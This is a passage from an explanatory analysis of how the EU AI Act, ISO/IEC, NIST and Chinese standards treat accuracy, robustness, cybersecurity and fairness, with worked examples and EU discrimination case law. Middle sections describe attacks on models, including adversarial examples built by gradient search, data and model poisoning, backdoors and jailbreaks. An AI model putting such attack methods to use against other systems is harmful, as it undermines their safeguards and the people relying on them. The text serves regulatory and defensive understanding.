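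The last choice is the threshold. Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, proposes as a general minimum the average accuracy of humans at the same task, or that of a conventional technical system if one is in common use and does better. Schnurr would also include in the comparison any AI systems that already do the task to an established standard, but would not require a new system to match an exceptional one. This fits the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which describes the state of the art in terms of accepted good practice. A system below the minimum could still go on sale if its provider showed that the benefits to society outweighed the risks.

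A human benchmark is easy to understand, but it still requires a choice of metric. Suppose doctors at the clinic would find 150 of the 200 ill people and raise 300 false alarms. Their accuracy would be 96.5%, so the all-clear model would pass and the detector would fail. If the clinic compared recall instead, the doctors would score 75% and the results would be reversed. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether a model should have to beat humans on one metric or all of them, and whether it should be compared with an average human or the best one.

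### Should providers choose the metric?

If providers choose the metric, they may choose one that makes their product look good. The detector cleared 8,840 people, of whom 8,820 were healthy, so its provider could truthfully advertise 99.8% accuracy in ruling out the disease. The melanoma app, which also claimed 99.8%, may have used this kind of figure, because the news headline that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite refers to accuracy "in ruling out cancer". Even the all-clear model would score 98% on this measure, because so few people are ill.

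The AI Act's duty to justify the metric partly protects against this. But the justification goes in the technical documentation, so a hospital that has only the instructions for use might see the metric and its value but not the reasons for choosing it. In hiring, where providers can assess their own systems, there may be no outside check on those reasons before the product is sold. Article 15 does not yet apply to any system, so it is too early to know how often providers will take advantage of this.

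The main argument for letting providers choose the metric is that no metric suits every use. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that uniform metrics or thresholds cannot work across the range of high-risk systems. A compulsory metric can also reward bad models. If the law required only high recall, a model that flagged all 10,000 people would meet the requirement with 100% recall, even though its precision would be 2%.

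This is a convincing argument against one metric for all high-risk systems, but it doesn't rule out common metrics for a narrower field, such as skin cancer screening. Schnurr recommends guidelines or standards for each area of risk, with agreed metrics, testing procedures and test sets for providers to choose from. Buyers could then compare products more easily, and providers would have less uncertainty about what the law expects. The drawback is that experts would have to agree on suitable measures for every area and keep them up to date. Amazon and Microsoft were among the organisations that supported the project behind the paper, though two public regulators did as well.

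For yes-or-no decisions, a simpler rule would have providers declare the four counts in the confusion matrix, for the whole test set and for each relevant group, and say where the test data came from. This would make it harder to hide poor performance by choosing a favorable metric. A hospital could use the counts to calculate any of the measures in the table above, and to estimate the precision for its own patients if it knew roughly how many of them were ill. Providers could still pick an easy test set. The rule also would not help much with a chatbot, whose answers can be partly right, or correct but useless to the person who asked.

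## Robustness: naming what must stay stable and under which changes

A declared accuracy describes how a system performed on one set of test data, and it may not hold for other data. For any system described as robust, Tamponi and colleagues ask "robustness of what?" and "robustness to what?" The first question is about which aspect of performance has to stay stable, such as the share of tumours a model finds. The second is about the changes the system has to withstand, such as a blurry scan, a new hospital or deliberate tampering. A usable definition also needs a limit on how far performance may fall.

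The "all-clear" model in the screening example, which flags nobody, shows why the first question matters. It ignores the scan, so neither blur nor an attack can change its answers. Its accuracy would stay at 98% as long as the share of ill people stayed the same, so it is perfectly robust but useless. Tamponi and colleagues therefore place robustness testing after a system has shown adequate performance in normal conditions.

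### Accidents and attacks in the AI Act

The EU AI Act distinguishes deliberate changes from unintended ones. Under Article 15(4), high-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Slightly different images from a new X-ray machine would probably count, as would a badly formatted CV. The provider must take technical and organisational measures, which may include backups and fail-safe plans.

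Article 15(4) also covers feedback loops in systems that keep learning after they go on sale. Suppose a hiring screener learns from the job performance of the people it selected. If it wrongly marks down graduates of one college, employers hire none of them, and the screener never gets the data that would correct the mistake. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, note that researchers usually study this problem as a fairness issue. They add that a model can change the population it judges even after it stops learning. Article 15(4)'s sentence on feedback loops does not mention models that have stopped learning, but their providers may still have to address this effect to keep accuracy consistent.

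Article 15(5), on cybersecurity, covers attacks. It lists adversarial examples, data poisoning (manipulating the training data) and model poisoning (tampering with a ready-made component used in training). It also lists confidentiality attacks and "model flaws", a term with no established meaning in machine learning, according to Nolte and colleagues.

Machine-learning researchers usually treat resistance to accidents and resistance to attacks as two branches of robustness. According to Nolte and colleagues, the EU did the same in expert guidelines from 2019 and a Commission white paper from 2020. The Commission's first draft of the Act moved resistance to attacks under cybersecurity in 2021, although Recital 27 still reflects the older meaning.

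The boundary between robustness and cybersecurity is not entirely clear. The EU's earlier Cybersecurity Act covers threats whether or not anyone intended them, and a certificate under it can count towards the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. A provider also may not know whether dirt or sabotage caused a system to misread an image.

The split also affects which European standard a provider will use. The draft on cybersecurity, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), went out for enquiry in May 2026. It has sections on testing against attacks, assumptions about what the attacker knows, and acceptance criteria. It defines an adversarial example as a small change to a typical input that leads to significantly different and unwanted behaviour, so a speck of dust could meet the definition without any attacker. The robustness standard, prEN 18229-5, is only a new project at DIN, so providers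 may well get detailed European guidance on attacks before any on blur or drift.

### The level, its consistency and its duration

Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate" level of robustness and cybersecurity, Article 15(4) requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, and Article 15(5) requires them to be "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues read "as resilient as possible" as explaining what "appropriate" means for robustness, which would make the robustness duty stricter than the cybersecurity duty. They suggest the reason may be that providers control faults in their own systems better than they control attackers.

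This reading fits the wording, but the difference may be small in practice. As with accuracy, both levels depend on the system's purpose and the state of the art, and the Act allows some remaining risk. It does not specify whether, for example, 88% accuracy on blurry images is enough.

Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act does not define what performing "consistently" means, and that researchers often measure the variability of performance by its variance. If $m_t$ is the accuracy in month $t$ and $\bar m$ is the average over $T$ months, the variance is

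$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(m_t-\bar m)^2$$

Accuracy can have a low variance even while it steadily declines. Suppose one system's monthly accuracy is 92%, 91%, 90%, 89% and 88%, which gives an average of 90% and a variance of 2. Another system alternates between 93% and 87% over six months, with the same average but a variance of 9. The first system seems to be getting worse, despite its lower variance. A provider would need to track the trend as well as the variance, and to allow for changes in measured accuracy caused by random differences between data samples.

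The system must perform consistently throughout its "lifecycle", another word the Act does not define. Elsewhere the Act uses "lifetime", which might mean only the period when the system is in use, whereas "lifecycle" could run from design to retirement. The requirements do not apply to development and testing before a system goes on the market, unless the provider tests it in real-world conditions. But Nolte and colleagues think "lifecycle" may imply that providers should consider robustness from the design stage.

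ISO/IEC (2025) takes the broad view of robustness in 24029-3, its draft standard on statistical methods. It asks developers to specify robustness objectives at the outset and check them at later stages. For example, moving a neural network to different hardware can change the precision of its arithmetic, so the developer should check that the network still meets its thresholds. Once the network is in use, someone must regularly collect new data and repeat the assessment, more often if the risks are high.

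The duty applies to the whole AI system, whereas most research tests only the model inside it. Suppose a model classifies 88 of 100 blurry images correctly, and a separate detector sends doubtful images to a doctor. The detector catches 10 of the 12 mistakes and also sends on 5 images that the model got right. The system now classifies 85 images by itself, 83 of them correctly, or about 98%. The detector has made the system more robust without changing the model, provided that the doctor has time for the other 15 images.

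### The gap for general-purpose models

Article 55 requires adversarial testing and an "adequate" level of cybersecurity protection for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Neither requirement applies to general-purpose models without systemic risk. As Nolte and colleagues point out, Article 55 has no equivalent of Article 15(4), so it doesn't require a model to cope with noisy data or distribution shift.

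If a large language model answers questions well in standard English but poorly when users make typing mistakes, Article 55 would not require its provider to fix this. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to bypass its safety rules, would be a cybersecurity matter. If another company built a hiring screener on the same model, Article 15 would require it to make the screener robust to typing mistakes, though it might be unable to retrain the model.

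Nolte and colleagues suggest the gap may be a by-product of the negotiations, because the first draft of the Act did not address general-purpose models. They also consider whether "adequate" protection is less than the "appropriate" protection that high-risk systems need. The French, German, Spanish and Italian versions each use one word for both terms, which suggests the difference in the English wording means little.

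### Other definitions of robustness

ISO/IEC's draft defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance "under any circumstances". No system can do that, but the draft narrows the definition by requiring assessors to document the system's intended domain, meaning the inputs it is supposed to handle, and to state whether they are testing unusual conditions inside that domain or conditions outside it. For a speech recogniser designed for the German spoken in Germany, background noise is inside the domain and Austrian German is outside it. The draft also classes resistance to adversarial examples as a form of in-domain robustness.

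A change in who uses a system can also be a robustness problem. The draft's example is a speech recogniser intended for equal numbers of men and women but used where 80% of the speakers are men. Suppose it gets 96% of men's words right and 86% of women's. Its overall accuracy is 91% in the intended domain and 94% in the new one. If 80% of the speakers were women, it would be 88%. The model is the same in all three cases, so a developer who saw only the overall figure could mistake the rise to 94% for an improvement in the model.

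NIST's definition refers to "a variety of circumstances", which is easier to satisfy than "any". But NIST also says a robust system should limit harm to people when it operates in an unexpected setting. A system could do that by declining to answer, though this would lower its measured performance. NIST covers adversarial examples and data poisoning under a separate characteristic, "secure and resilient", but acknowledges that resilience is related to robustness.

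China's GB/T 45654-2025, in CSET's translation, defines seven terms of its own, but robustness is not one of them. Its requirements for models and services also include no measure of stable performance. They do require providers to monitor inputs for attacks, regularly inspect models for backdoors (hidden behaviours that an attacker can trigger) and keep backups so that the service can continue. The standard covers public generative AI services, so its lack of a definition does not show what Chinese rules require of other systems, such as medical classifiers.

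| Text | What must stay stable | Under which changes | Where attacks belong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Performance of the high-risk system | Errors, faults, inconsistencies; feedback loops | Cybersecurity |
| AI Act, Article 55 | No robustness duty | None named | Cybersecurity |
| ISO/IEC draft 24029-3 | Performance on a metric the assessor chooses | "Any circumstances", narrowed by the assessor | Robustness |
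| NIST framework | Level of performance | A variety of circumstances, including unexpected uses | Security and resilience |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Continuity of the service | Failures that call for backup and recovery | Monitoring and backdoor checks |

### Testing for corruption and drift

The simplest robustness test measures performance twice, on normal data and on changed data. The test for corruption adds noise, blur or typing mistakes to existing inputs. The test for drift uses data from a later date or a different place. If $m$ is the chosen metric and $\tau$ is the largest drop the assessor will tolerate, the system passes when

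$$m_{\text{normal}} - m_{\text{changed}} < \tau$$

ISO/IEC's draft requires assessors to set this threshold before the test and justify it, but does not suggest a value. Nolte and colleagues warn that a model may look more robust under some accuracy metrics than others, which would allow "robustness hacking".

Corruption tests can use matched pairs, such as the same photograph with and without noise, so any difference in the result comes from the noise. Drift tests usually compare two separate datasets, which may differ in several ways. In the tuberculosis study that Tamponi and colleagues describe, the American X-rays came from different patients and also included other lung abnormalities, so a drop in performance could reflect a harder task as well as a new population.

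Some robustness tests only compare outputs, so they don't require knowing the correct answers. For example, a developer can add a random web address to a social media post and check whether a classifier changes its verdict. In a non-binding guide for providers, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), describes a hypothetical system that detects false reports to the authorities. The provider randomly changes 5% of the words in each report to see how the output responds. This is easy to do, but a random change can alter a report's meaning, for example by removing the word "not", in which case a robust system arguably should change its answer.

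### Searching for attacks

Random changes are a poor guide to what an attacker could achieve. An attack test searches for the change that does the most damage, within a limit on its size. For an image $x$ with the correct label $y$, the tester looks for an alteration $\delta$ no larger than $\varepsilon$ that makes the model $f$ give the wrong answer:

$$f(x+\delta) \neq y, \qquad \|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon$$

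One common method, the fast gradient sign method, calculates which way to adjust each pixel to increase the model's error, then moves each one by $\varepsilon$ in a single step. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and brings the image back within the limit if it goes outside. Both methods appear in ISO/IEC's draft, which measures the share of inputs that the model misclassifies under a fixed maximum change.

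A failed attack does not prove a model is safe, because a better search might succeed. Measured accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on the model's accuracy against the worst alteration of the permitted size. The figure also depends on $\varepsilon$ and on what the attacker knows. An attacker who can inspect the model's internal calculations can often find a harmful change more easily than one who sees only its answers. If a provider reports "40% under attack" without these details, a buyer lacks most of the information needed to interpret it.

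### Proving that no small change matters

Formal methods can rule out failures that a search might miss. In the procedure set out in ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), the developer describes the network as a mathematical function, states the property it should have, and runs a tool that returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. One such property is that a picture of a car keeps the label "car" under any rotation of up to 5 degrees.

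Here is a very small invented case. A model has two inputs, $a$ and $b$, and answers "car" when the score $3a - 2b$ is above zero. For one image, $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.4$, so the score is 1. If each input can vary by up to 0.1, the lowest possible score is

$$3(0.5) - 2(0.5) = 0.5$$

This is still above zero, so no change of that size can alter the answer. If each input can vary by 0.25, the score can fall to −0.25, and the inputs that produce it are a counterexample.

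Real networks have far more inputs and many layers of calculation, so trying every possibility is infeasible. There are about $10^{7398}$ possible colour images of only 32 by 32 pixels. One family of tools instead calculates a range of possible values at each layer and passes it on to the next. These ranges tend to become too wide, and if the final range includes a wrong answer that no real input would produce, the result is inconclusive.

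Most proofs are also local, covering small changes to one test image and guaranteeing nothing about other images. A global proof covers every permitted input, but developers must be able to specify those inputs. ISO/IEC gives aircraft collision avoidance as a suitable case because each input has a clear meaning. Permitted inputs are much harder to specify when they are pixels. In one of AESIA's worked examples, an employee promotion system, the provider cannot develop a suitable formal method, so it combines statistical and empirical tests instead.

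### Estimating how often a system fails

Statistical methods can cover a wider range of conditions than formal proofs, but they don't provide the same guarantee. ISO/IEC's draft describes ways to measure drops in performance and to estimate the probability that a system fails under random changes. The system passes if that probability is below a limit the assessor chose in advance.

If a tester applies 3,000 random changes to an image and the model's answer never changes, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 such changes would alter the answer. That may be good enough for camera noise, but it gives little assurance against an attacker, who needs only one harmful change and will search for it.

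The standard is still a draft. The vote on it closed on 28 April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project entry in the catalogue of Serbia's standards body. The series also covers only neural networks, although high-risk systems can use other kinds of model.

Tamponi and colleagues want standards to go further and list the relevant changes for each domain, with a repository of recommended tests that providers could help update. Like Schnurr's proposal for accuracy, this would make products easier to compare. But providers could train on the listed changes. A model trained on thousands of images with the listed kind of blur may do well on the official test and still fail on images taken through a dirty lens. Keeping some test data secret would reduce this problem.

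### One classifier with three scores

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 95% of clean images, 88% of corrupted images and 40% of images altered by an attacker. Each legal regime would use these scores differently.

| Regime | 95% clean | 88% corrupted | 40% under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk system | Accuracy, declared under Article 15(3) | Robustness, Article 15(4) | Cybersecurity, Article 15(5) |
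| AI Act, general-purpose model with systemic risk | No accuracy duty under Article 55 | No robustness duty under Article 55 | Cybersecurity, Article 55 |
| ISO/IEC draft 24029-3 | Baseline | Robustness: a drop of 7 points | Robustness: a drop of 55 points |
| NIST framework | Accuracy | Robustness | Security and resilience |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Not a required measure | Not a required measure | Attack monitoring, but no required score |

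The second and last rows assume that the same scores came from a general-purpose model and a public generative AI service, because the rules in those rows would not apply to an ordinary image classifier. China has a separate test of whether a chatbot refuses dangerous questions.

A provider could truthfully call this classifier robust under the AI Act's use of the word if 88% were good enough for the classifier's purpose. Under ISO/IEC's definition, the provider would have to say which kind of robustness it meant. With a limit of 10 points, the classifier passes the corruption test but fails the attack test, and with a limit of 6, it fails both. A hospital that reads "robust" in a brochure should therefore ask for the scores and the tests behind them.

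The three scores are also hard to combine. If 20% of images were corrupted and 1% came from an attacker, average accuracy would be about 93%. That average could understate the risk, because an attacker would choose the cases where a wrong answer benefits them most, such as a fraudulent insurance claim. How much weight to give the 40% score depends on whether anyone has a reason to attack. Tamponi and colleagues contrast self-driving cars, where protection against attacks is crucial, with an epidemiologist's model of how a virus spreads, where it may not matter.

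### Training against attacks can cost accuracy

The definition also affects training. An ordinary learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, $\theta$, to minimise its average error, or loss $L$, on the training examples:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Adversarial training replaces each example with the most damaging version the developer's search can find, and minimises the error on those instead:

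$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta\|\leq\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta), y_i\big)$$

A developer who cares only about robustness to blur and noise would use a method that takes less compute, such as adding blurred and noisy copies of images to the training data.

Adversarial training can lower accuracy on clean images. Suppose a model can classify a scan using either of two clues. A faint texture gives the right answer 95% of the time, but an attacker can reverse it with invisible changes to the pixels. The shape of a visible lump gives the right answer only 85% of the time, but an attacker can't alter it without visibly changing the image. Ordinary training favours the texture, which gives 95% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack. Adversarial training favours the lump, which gives 85% in both cases. If attackers tampered with fewer than about one in ten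 images, the texture would still give more correct answers overall.

Researchers disagree about whether real models face such a choice. Nolte and colleagues cite three studies, from 2019 and 2022, in which improving robustness reduced accuracy on test data. They also cite two from 2020 in which researchers argue that a model can have both. In the example, a model could have both if the scan contained a third clue as reliable as the texture and as hard to alter as the lump, and if training could find it. NIST says only that accuracy and robustness "can be in tension".

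The trade-off between accuracy and robustness also depends on how developers build the model. Tamponi and colleagues report that some architectures balance the two better than others. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales values inside a network during training, can improve accuracy but makes some models more vulnerable to attack. Poor training data can cause an adversarially trained model to overfit, and it may then seem more robust than it is if testers use weak attacks.

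Now suppose the provider of the classifier trains a second version against attacks, with these invented results:

| | Clean | Corrupted | Under attack | Drop from corruption | Drop from attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 95% | 88% | 40% | 7 points | 55 points |
| Second version | 87% | 82% | 60% | 5 points | 27 points |

The second version is clearly better under attack. On corrupted images, which version is better depends on what has to stay stable. If accuracy may drop by at most 6 points, the second version passes and the first fails, even though the first classifies more of the corrupted images correctly. A hospital with poor scanners and no likely attackers would be better off with the first version. An assessor could avoid this problem by setting a minimum accuracy on corrupted images as well as a maximum drop.

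Under Article 9 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system has to consider all three scores and find an "appropriate balance" between the measures it takes to meet the requirements. The provider still has a reason to train against attacks if they count as a cybersecurity issue instead of a robustness issue. But the accuracy declaration would show 87% for the second version and 95% for the first, so a buyer who compared only those figures would choose the version that is easier to attack.

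## Fairness in EU law and in the technical standards

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, but has no matching fairness requirement. The closest is Article 10's duty to look for bias in data. Article 10 gives no metric, and neither does EU discrimination law, which applies to employers whether or not they use AI.

### Looking for bias in the data

Under Article 10, providers must examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or result in unlawful discrimination. They must then take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases, according to the European Commission's *Article 10* page. The data must also be "sufficiently representative" of the people on whom the system will be used.

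Suppose the provider of the hiring screener trains it on ten years of recruiters' decisions, in which 20% of men and 12% of women were invited to interview. Recital 67 of the Act says that historical data can contain biases that perpetuate and amplify existing discrimination, so the provider has to look into this gap. But Article 10 does not specify how large a gap needs correcting, or whether the provider should aim for equal selection rates or equal error rates. The provider could add more women's applications to make the data more representative, but the model would still learn from the decisions of recruiters who preferred men.

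Article 10 is also mainly about data, and good data do not guarantee fair decisions. A provider could train a model on balanced data and then choose a cut-off score that few older applicants reach.

### Using sensitive data to find bias

To compare selection rates by ethnicity, a provider has to know or estimate applicants' ethnicity. EU data protection law generally prohibits the use of such "special categories" of data, which also include religion, health and sexual orientation. Article 10(5) of the original AI Act made an exception for providers who needed the data to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems. In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus replaced that paragraph with a broader exception in a new Article 4a.

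A provider may use sensitive data to detect and correct bias only if it cannot do so effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must secure the sensitive data, restrict who can see them, keep them from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. It must also record why it needed them.

The main change is that deployers of high-risk systems can now use the exception, as can providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. An employer could therefore test the screener on its own applicants, and the chatbot's provider could check whether answers differ by a user's religion. Article 4a does not require these deployers and providers to look for bias. According to the European Union's amending regulation, deployers can cause bias too, and lower-risk systems, such as some tools for scoring permit applications, can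 also shut people out of public services. The exception already applies, so the screener's provider can use it to prepare for its Article 10 duties, which begin in December 2027.

Data protection authorities and campaigners had reservations about this expansion. The National Law Review reports that in January 2026 the EU's data protection bodies recommended that such processing remain strictly necessary and clearly limited in scope. The final law uses the words "strictly necessary" for all users, but EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, counts sensitive data among the areas where the Omnibus weakens or complicates safeguards. The European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) also considers the change problematic. Each organisation must meet the same conditions as before, so the added risk comes mostly from more organisations being allowed to hold data on people's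 health or ethnicity. But without such data, an employer may have no reliable way to discover that a tool rejects disabled applicants unusually often.

Sex and age are not special categories, so a provider can compare men with women, or younger with older applicants, without relying on Article 4a. Providers may therefore test for gaps by sex or age more often than for gaps by ethnicity or disability. Article 4a's conditions could also make repeated testing harder, because a provider that deletes its ethnicity data after correcting one version of a model may need to collect them again for the next. The ban on access by other parties might keep out independent auditors.

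The Omnibus also changed how equality bodies, the public agencies that deal with discrimination, get a provider's AI Act documentation. They could originally request it directly, but under the amended Article 77 they go through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain it from the provider if necessary. This could slow investigations, though the authorities must cooperate and act without undue delay.

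### Direct and indirect discrimination

EU equality law consists mainly of directives, which member states write into their national law. In employment, the directives cover sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation.

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of one of these characteristics. In 2018 Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled against a credit company whose scoring system used applicants' gender, native language, age and place of residence. The company had refused credit to a Finnish-speaking man who would have received it if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The tribunal did not need to compare approval rates, because the system used protected characteristics as inputs.

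Accurate statistics are generally no defence to direct discrimination. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice of the EU struck down an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums when the data showed different risks. The ban on direct discrimination has some exceptions, such as genuine occupational requirements, and the law gives employers more room to justify treating people differently by age.

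Indirect discrimination occurs, even without intent, when an apparently neutral rule would put people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless whoever applies the rule can justify it. In 2020 a court in Bologna found that Deliveroo's system for ranking riders discriminated indirectly. The system lowered the ranking of riders who missed a booked shift without cancelling in time, whatever their reason, so a rider on strike lost priority just like one who had overslept. The court reached this conclusion without a statistical comparison of groups.

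To justify a neutral rule, an employer must have a legitimate aim, and the rule must be an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. The Court of Justice applied this test in *CHEZ* (2015), a case about a Bulgarian electricity company that put meters at normal height elsewhere but six or seven metres up in a mainly Roma district, where residents could not easily read them. The court accepted preventing tampering as a legitimate aim, but the national court still had to check whether a less harmful method would work and whether the disadvantage to residents was out of proportion to the benefit.

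If the screener is meant to find applicants who will do the job well, the employer would need evidence that the score predicts job performance. A declared accuracy of 90% would not help much if it only measured agreement with past recruiters. The employer would also have to consider whether another tool could predict performance about as well while rejecting fewer people from the disadvantaged group.

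### Why European courts have no four-fifths rule

The Court of Justice came close to discussing a numerical threshold in *Seymour-Smith* (1999). British employees needed two years with an employer before they could claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition. The court said these figures did not appear to show that a "considerably smaller percentage" of women qualified. It added that a smaller gap might be enough if it persisted over a long period, and sent the case back to the British courts. A majority of the House of Lords then found that the gap was large and lasting enough to need justification, and that the government had justified it.

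The ratio in that case was 68.9/77.4, or about 0.89, which would pass the American four-fifths test. The gap looks larger when measured by failures, since women were about 1.4 times as likely as men to fail the condition. A developer who assumed that a ratio of 0.8 was safe in Europe could therefore be wrong.

Courts have good reasons to avoid a fixed ratio. The directives cover rules that "would" put a group at a disadvantage, so a claimant does not have to wait until enough people have suffered to produce reliable figures. They also let national law determine what evidence is acceptable, and statistics are only one option. A fixed ratio would treat a gap among 20 applicants the same as one among 20,000, and a lasting gap the same as one from a single bad month.

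A lack of statistics can also count against the employer. Once a claimant has established facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none. In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court of Justice applied this approach to a pay system that employees could not understand. If women showed that their average pay was lower than men's across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. The same reasoning could apply to a screener whose scores nobody can explain.

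### Can a developer automate the legal test?

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) argues that this flexibility prevents developers from turning EU law into a single fairness metric. Courts decide whom to compare, which disadvantage matters, how large it must be and whether it is justified, and their answers vary from case to case. Developers who build one set of answers into software make choices that the law leaves to judges.

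The researchers support using statistics because algorithmic discrimination is harder to notice than the kind people often recognise by intuition, such as a shop refusing to serve them. A rejected applicant rarely sees how the screener treated anyone else. Judges and claimants therefore need consistent figures, and the researchers propose conditional demographic disparity as a standard starting point.

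The measure compares a group's share of the rejected applicants with its share of the selected ones. In the notation used earlier, where $D$ is the decision and $A$ is a person's group, the demographic disparity for group $a$ is

$$DD = P(A=a \mid D=0) - P(A=a \mid D=1)$$

A positive figure means that the group makes up more of the rejected than of the selected. The conditional version makes the same comparison among people who are alike in some relevant respect, such as the job they applied for. Amazon, which added the measure to its SageMaker Clarify software, combines the results into an average weighted by the number of people, $n_i$, in each category:

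$$CDD = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i n_i\,DD_i$$

Here is an invented example.

| Job | Men applied | Men selected | Women applied | Women selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 800 | 400 | 200 | 100 |
| Administration | 200 | 40 | 800 | 160 |
| Total | 1,000 | 440 | 1,000 | 260 |

Women are about 57% of the rejected applicants and 37% of the selected ones, so the overall disparity is about 20 percentage points. But the screener selects the same share of men and women for each job, half of the applicants for engineering and a fifth for administration. Within each job, women therefore make up the same share of the rejected as of the selected, and the conditional disparity is zero. The overall gap arises because more women applied for administration, which was harder to get.

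Suppose instead that the first row is people with no career break and the second is people with one, all applying for the same job. The arithmetic is the same, so the conditional disparity is still zero. But the result is much more troubling legally, because preferring unbroken careers may itself be indirect discrimination against women. Somebody has to decide whether a career break is a legitimate reason to treat applicants differently, because the formula doesn't include that judgment.

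The measure can also understate a serious disadvantage to a small minority. If a screener selects 490 of 980 majority applicants but only 5 of 20 from a minority, the minority's selection rate is half the majority's. The demographic disparity is only about 2 percentage points, because the minority is a small part of both the rejected and the selected. An investigator would also need the selection rates.

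Like the selection-rate ratio, conditional demographic disparity needs no information about who was truly qualified, so it avoids relying on biased records of performance. The companion paper *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021) warns that equalised odds treats such records as accurate. If managers have underrated women for years, a model can satisfy equalised odds while reproducing those ratings. The paper argues that because EU law aims to reduce existing inequality, developers who choose such a metric should have to justify it.

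### Replies from later research

Some later research supports their main conclusion. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, compare fairness metrics with the reasoning of the Court of Justice. They show that both rest on moral assumptions that often go unstated, and they warn in the subtitle that "the law is not a decision tree".

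In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth argue that algorithmic bias, usually assumed to be indirect discrimination, is sometimes direct, for example when a model relies on a feature so closely tied to a protected characteristic that using it amounts to using the characteristic. An employer could not then defend the tool by showing that it predicts well. Conditional demographic disparity would be of limited use in such cases, because the treatment is unlawful even if the group as a whole does well.

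Deck, Müller and colleagues (2024) are more hopeful about the AI Act. In *Implications of the AI Act for Non-Discrimination Law and Algorithmic Fairness*, they observe that equality law mostly deals with individual cases after a system is in use, whereas fairness metrics are tools for designers. They think the Act could connect the two by making providers look for discrimination during development, but they see legal and technical problems with enforcing this and call for more specific requirements.

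These positions are largely compatible. A provider can't prove before launch that a court will find its screener lawful, but it can measure selection rates, look for proxies and fix obvious problems. It needs guidance on which measures to use and when a result is bad enough to act on, and standards are the most likely source.

### What the international documents on bias provide

The main international reference on bias is ISO/IEC TR 24027, which CEN-CENELEC, the European standards bodies, adopted unchanged as *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2023). Its contents list has separate headings for equalised odds, equality of opportunity (equal true-positive rates), demographic parity (equal selection rates) and predictive equality (equal false-positive rates). Predictive parity, the measure Northpointe used to defend COMPAS, has no separate heading. The document does not rank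 the metrics. It is a technical report, so it gives information but sets no requirements.

Its list of possible causes may be more useful to developers than its list of metrics. It covers biases in human thinking, in data and in engineering decisions. Under data, it lists Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the overall figures disappears or reverses within subgroups, as in the engineering and administration example.

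A second document, ISO/IEC TS 12791, covers how to address bias in models that sort items into categories or predict quantities. CEN-CENELEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024) is the European version, which organisations of any type or size can use. A developer might, for example, give underrepresented groups more weight in training. But the developer has to decide which gap to reduce before any technique can help. If the screener selects too few women, changing the training weights may help, but setting a lower cut-off score for women could itself be direct discrimination.

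Neither document gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. *Standardised bias?* (Davis and Schmidt, 2025) says that ISO/IEC TS 12791 avoids directly addressing the disagreement over what bias is and how to reduce it. That leaves both questions to the planned European standard.

### Who decides which bias is "unwanted"

The planned standard is prEN 18283. DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026) lists an English draft dated November 2026 for sale. The published scope includes "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification".

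The word "unwanted" is sensible because ISO and IEC use "bias" for any systematic difference in treatment, and a standard on bias needs some way to separate harmful differences from useful ones. A screener for hospital surgeons, for example, should favour people with medical degrees. *Operationalising AI bias standards* (Smith, 2023) traces "bias" to the game of bowls, where it described balls weighted on one side so that they curve. Players rely on that curve to reach the target.

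However, the scope appears to let the companies decide which differences count as unwanted. If the screener's specification includes a preference for applicants with five years of unbroken employment, and the tool therefore selects fewer women, the provider could argue that the difference follows from the specification and so is not unwanted. The provider could also write a specification that mentions sex and age but not disability, and then test only for the first two. If the specification allows a gap of up to 15 percentage points, a gap of 14 might not count as unwanted either.

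The scope also contains the words "in the context of the AI Act", which support a stricter reading. Article 10 covers bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination regardless of what the provider wants, so a specification should not be able to exclude it. The stricter reading is legally better because the Commission must check the standard against the Act before citing it. Much will depend on whether the detailed requirements make providers consider every protected characteristic and justify the gaps they accept.

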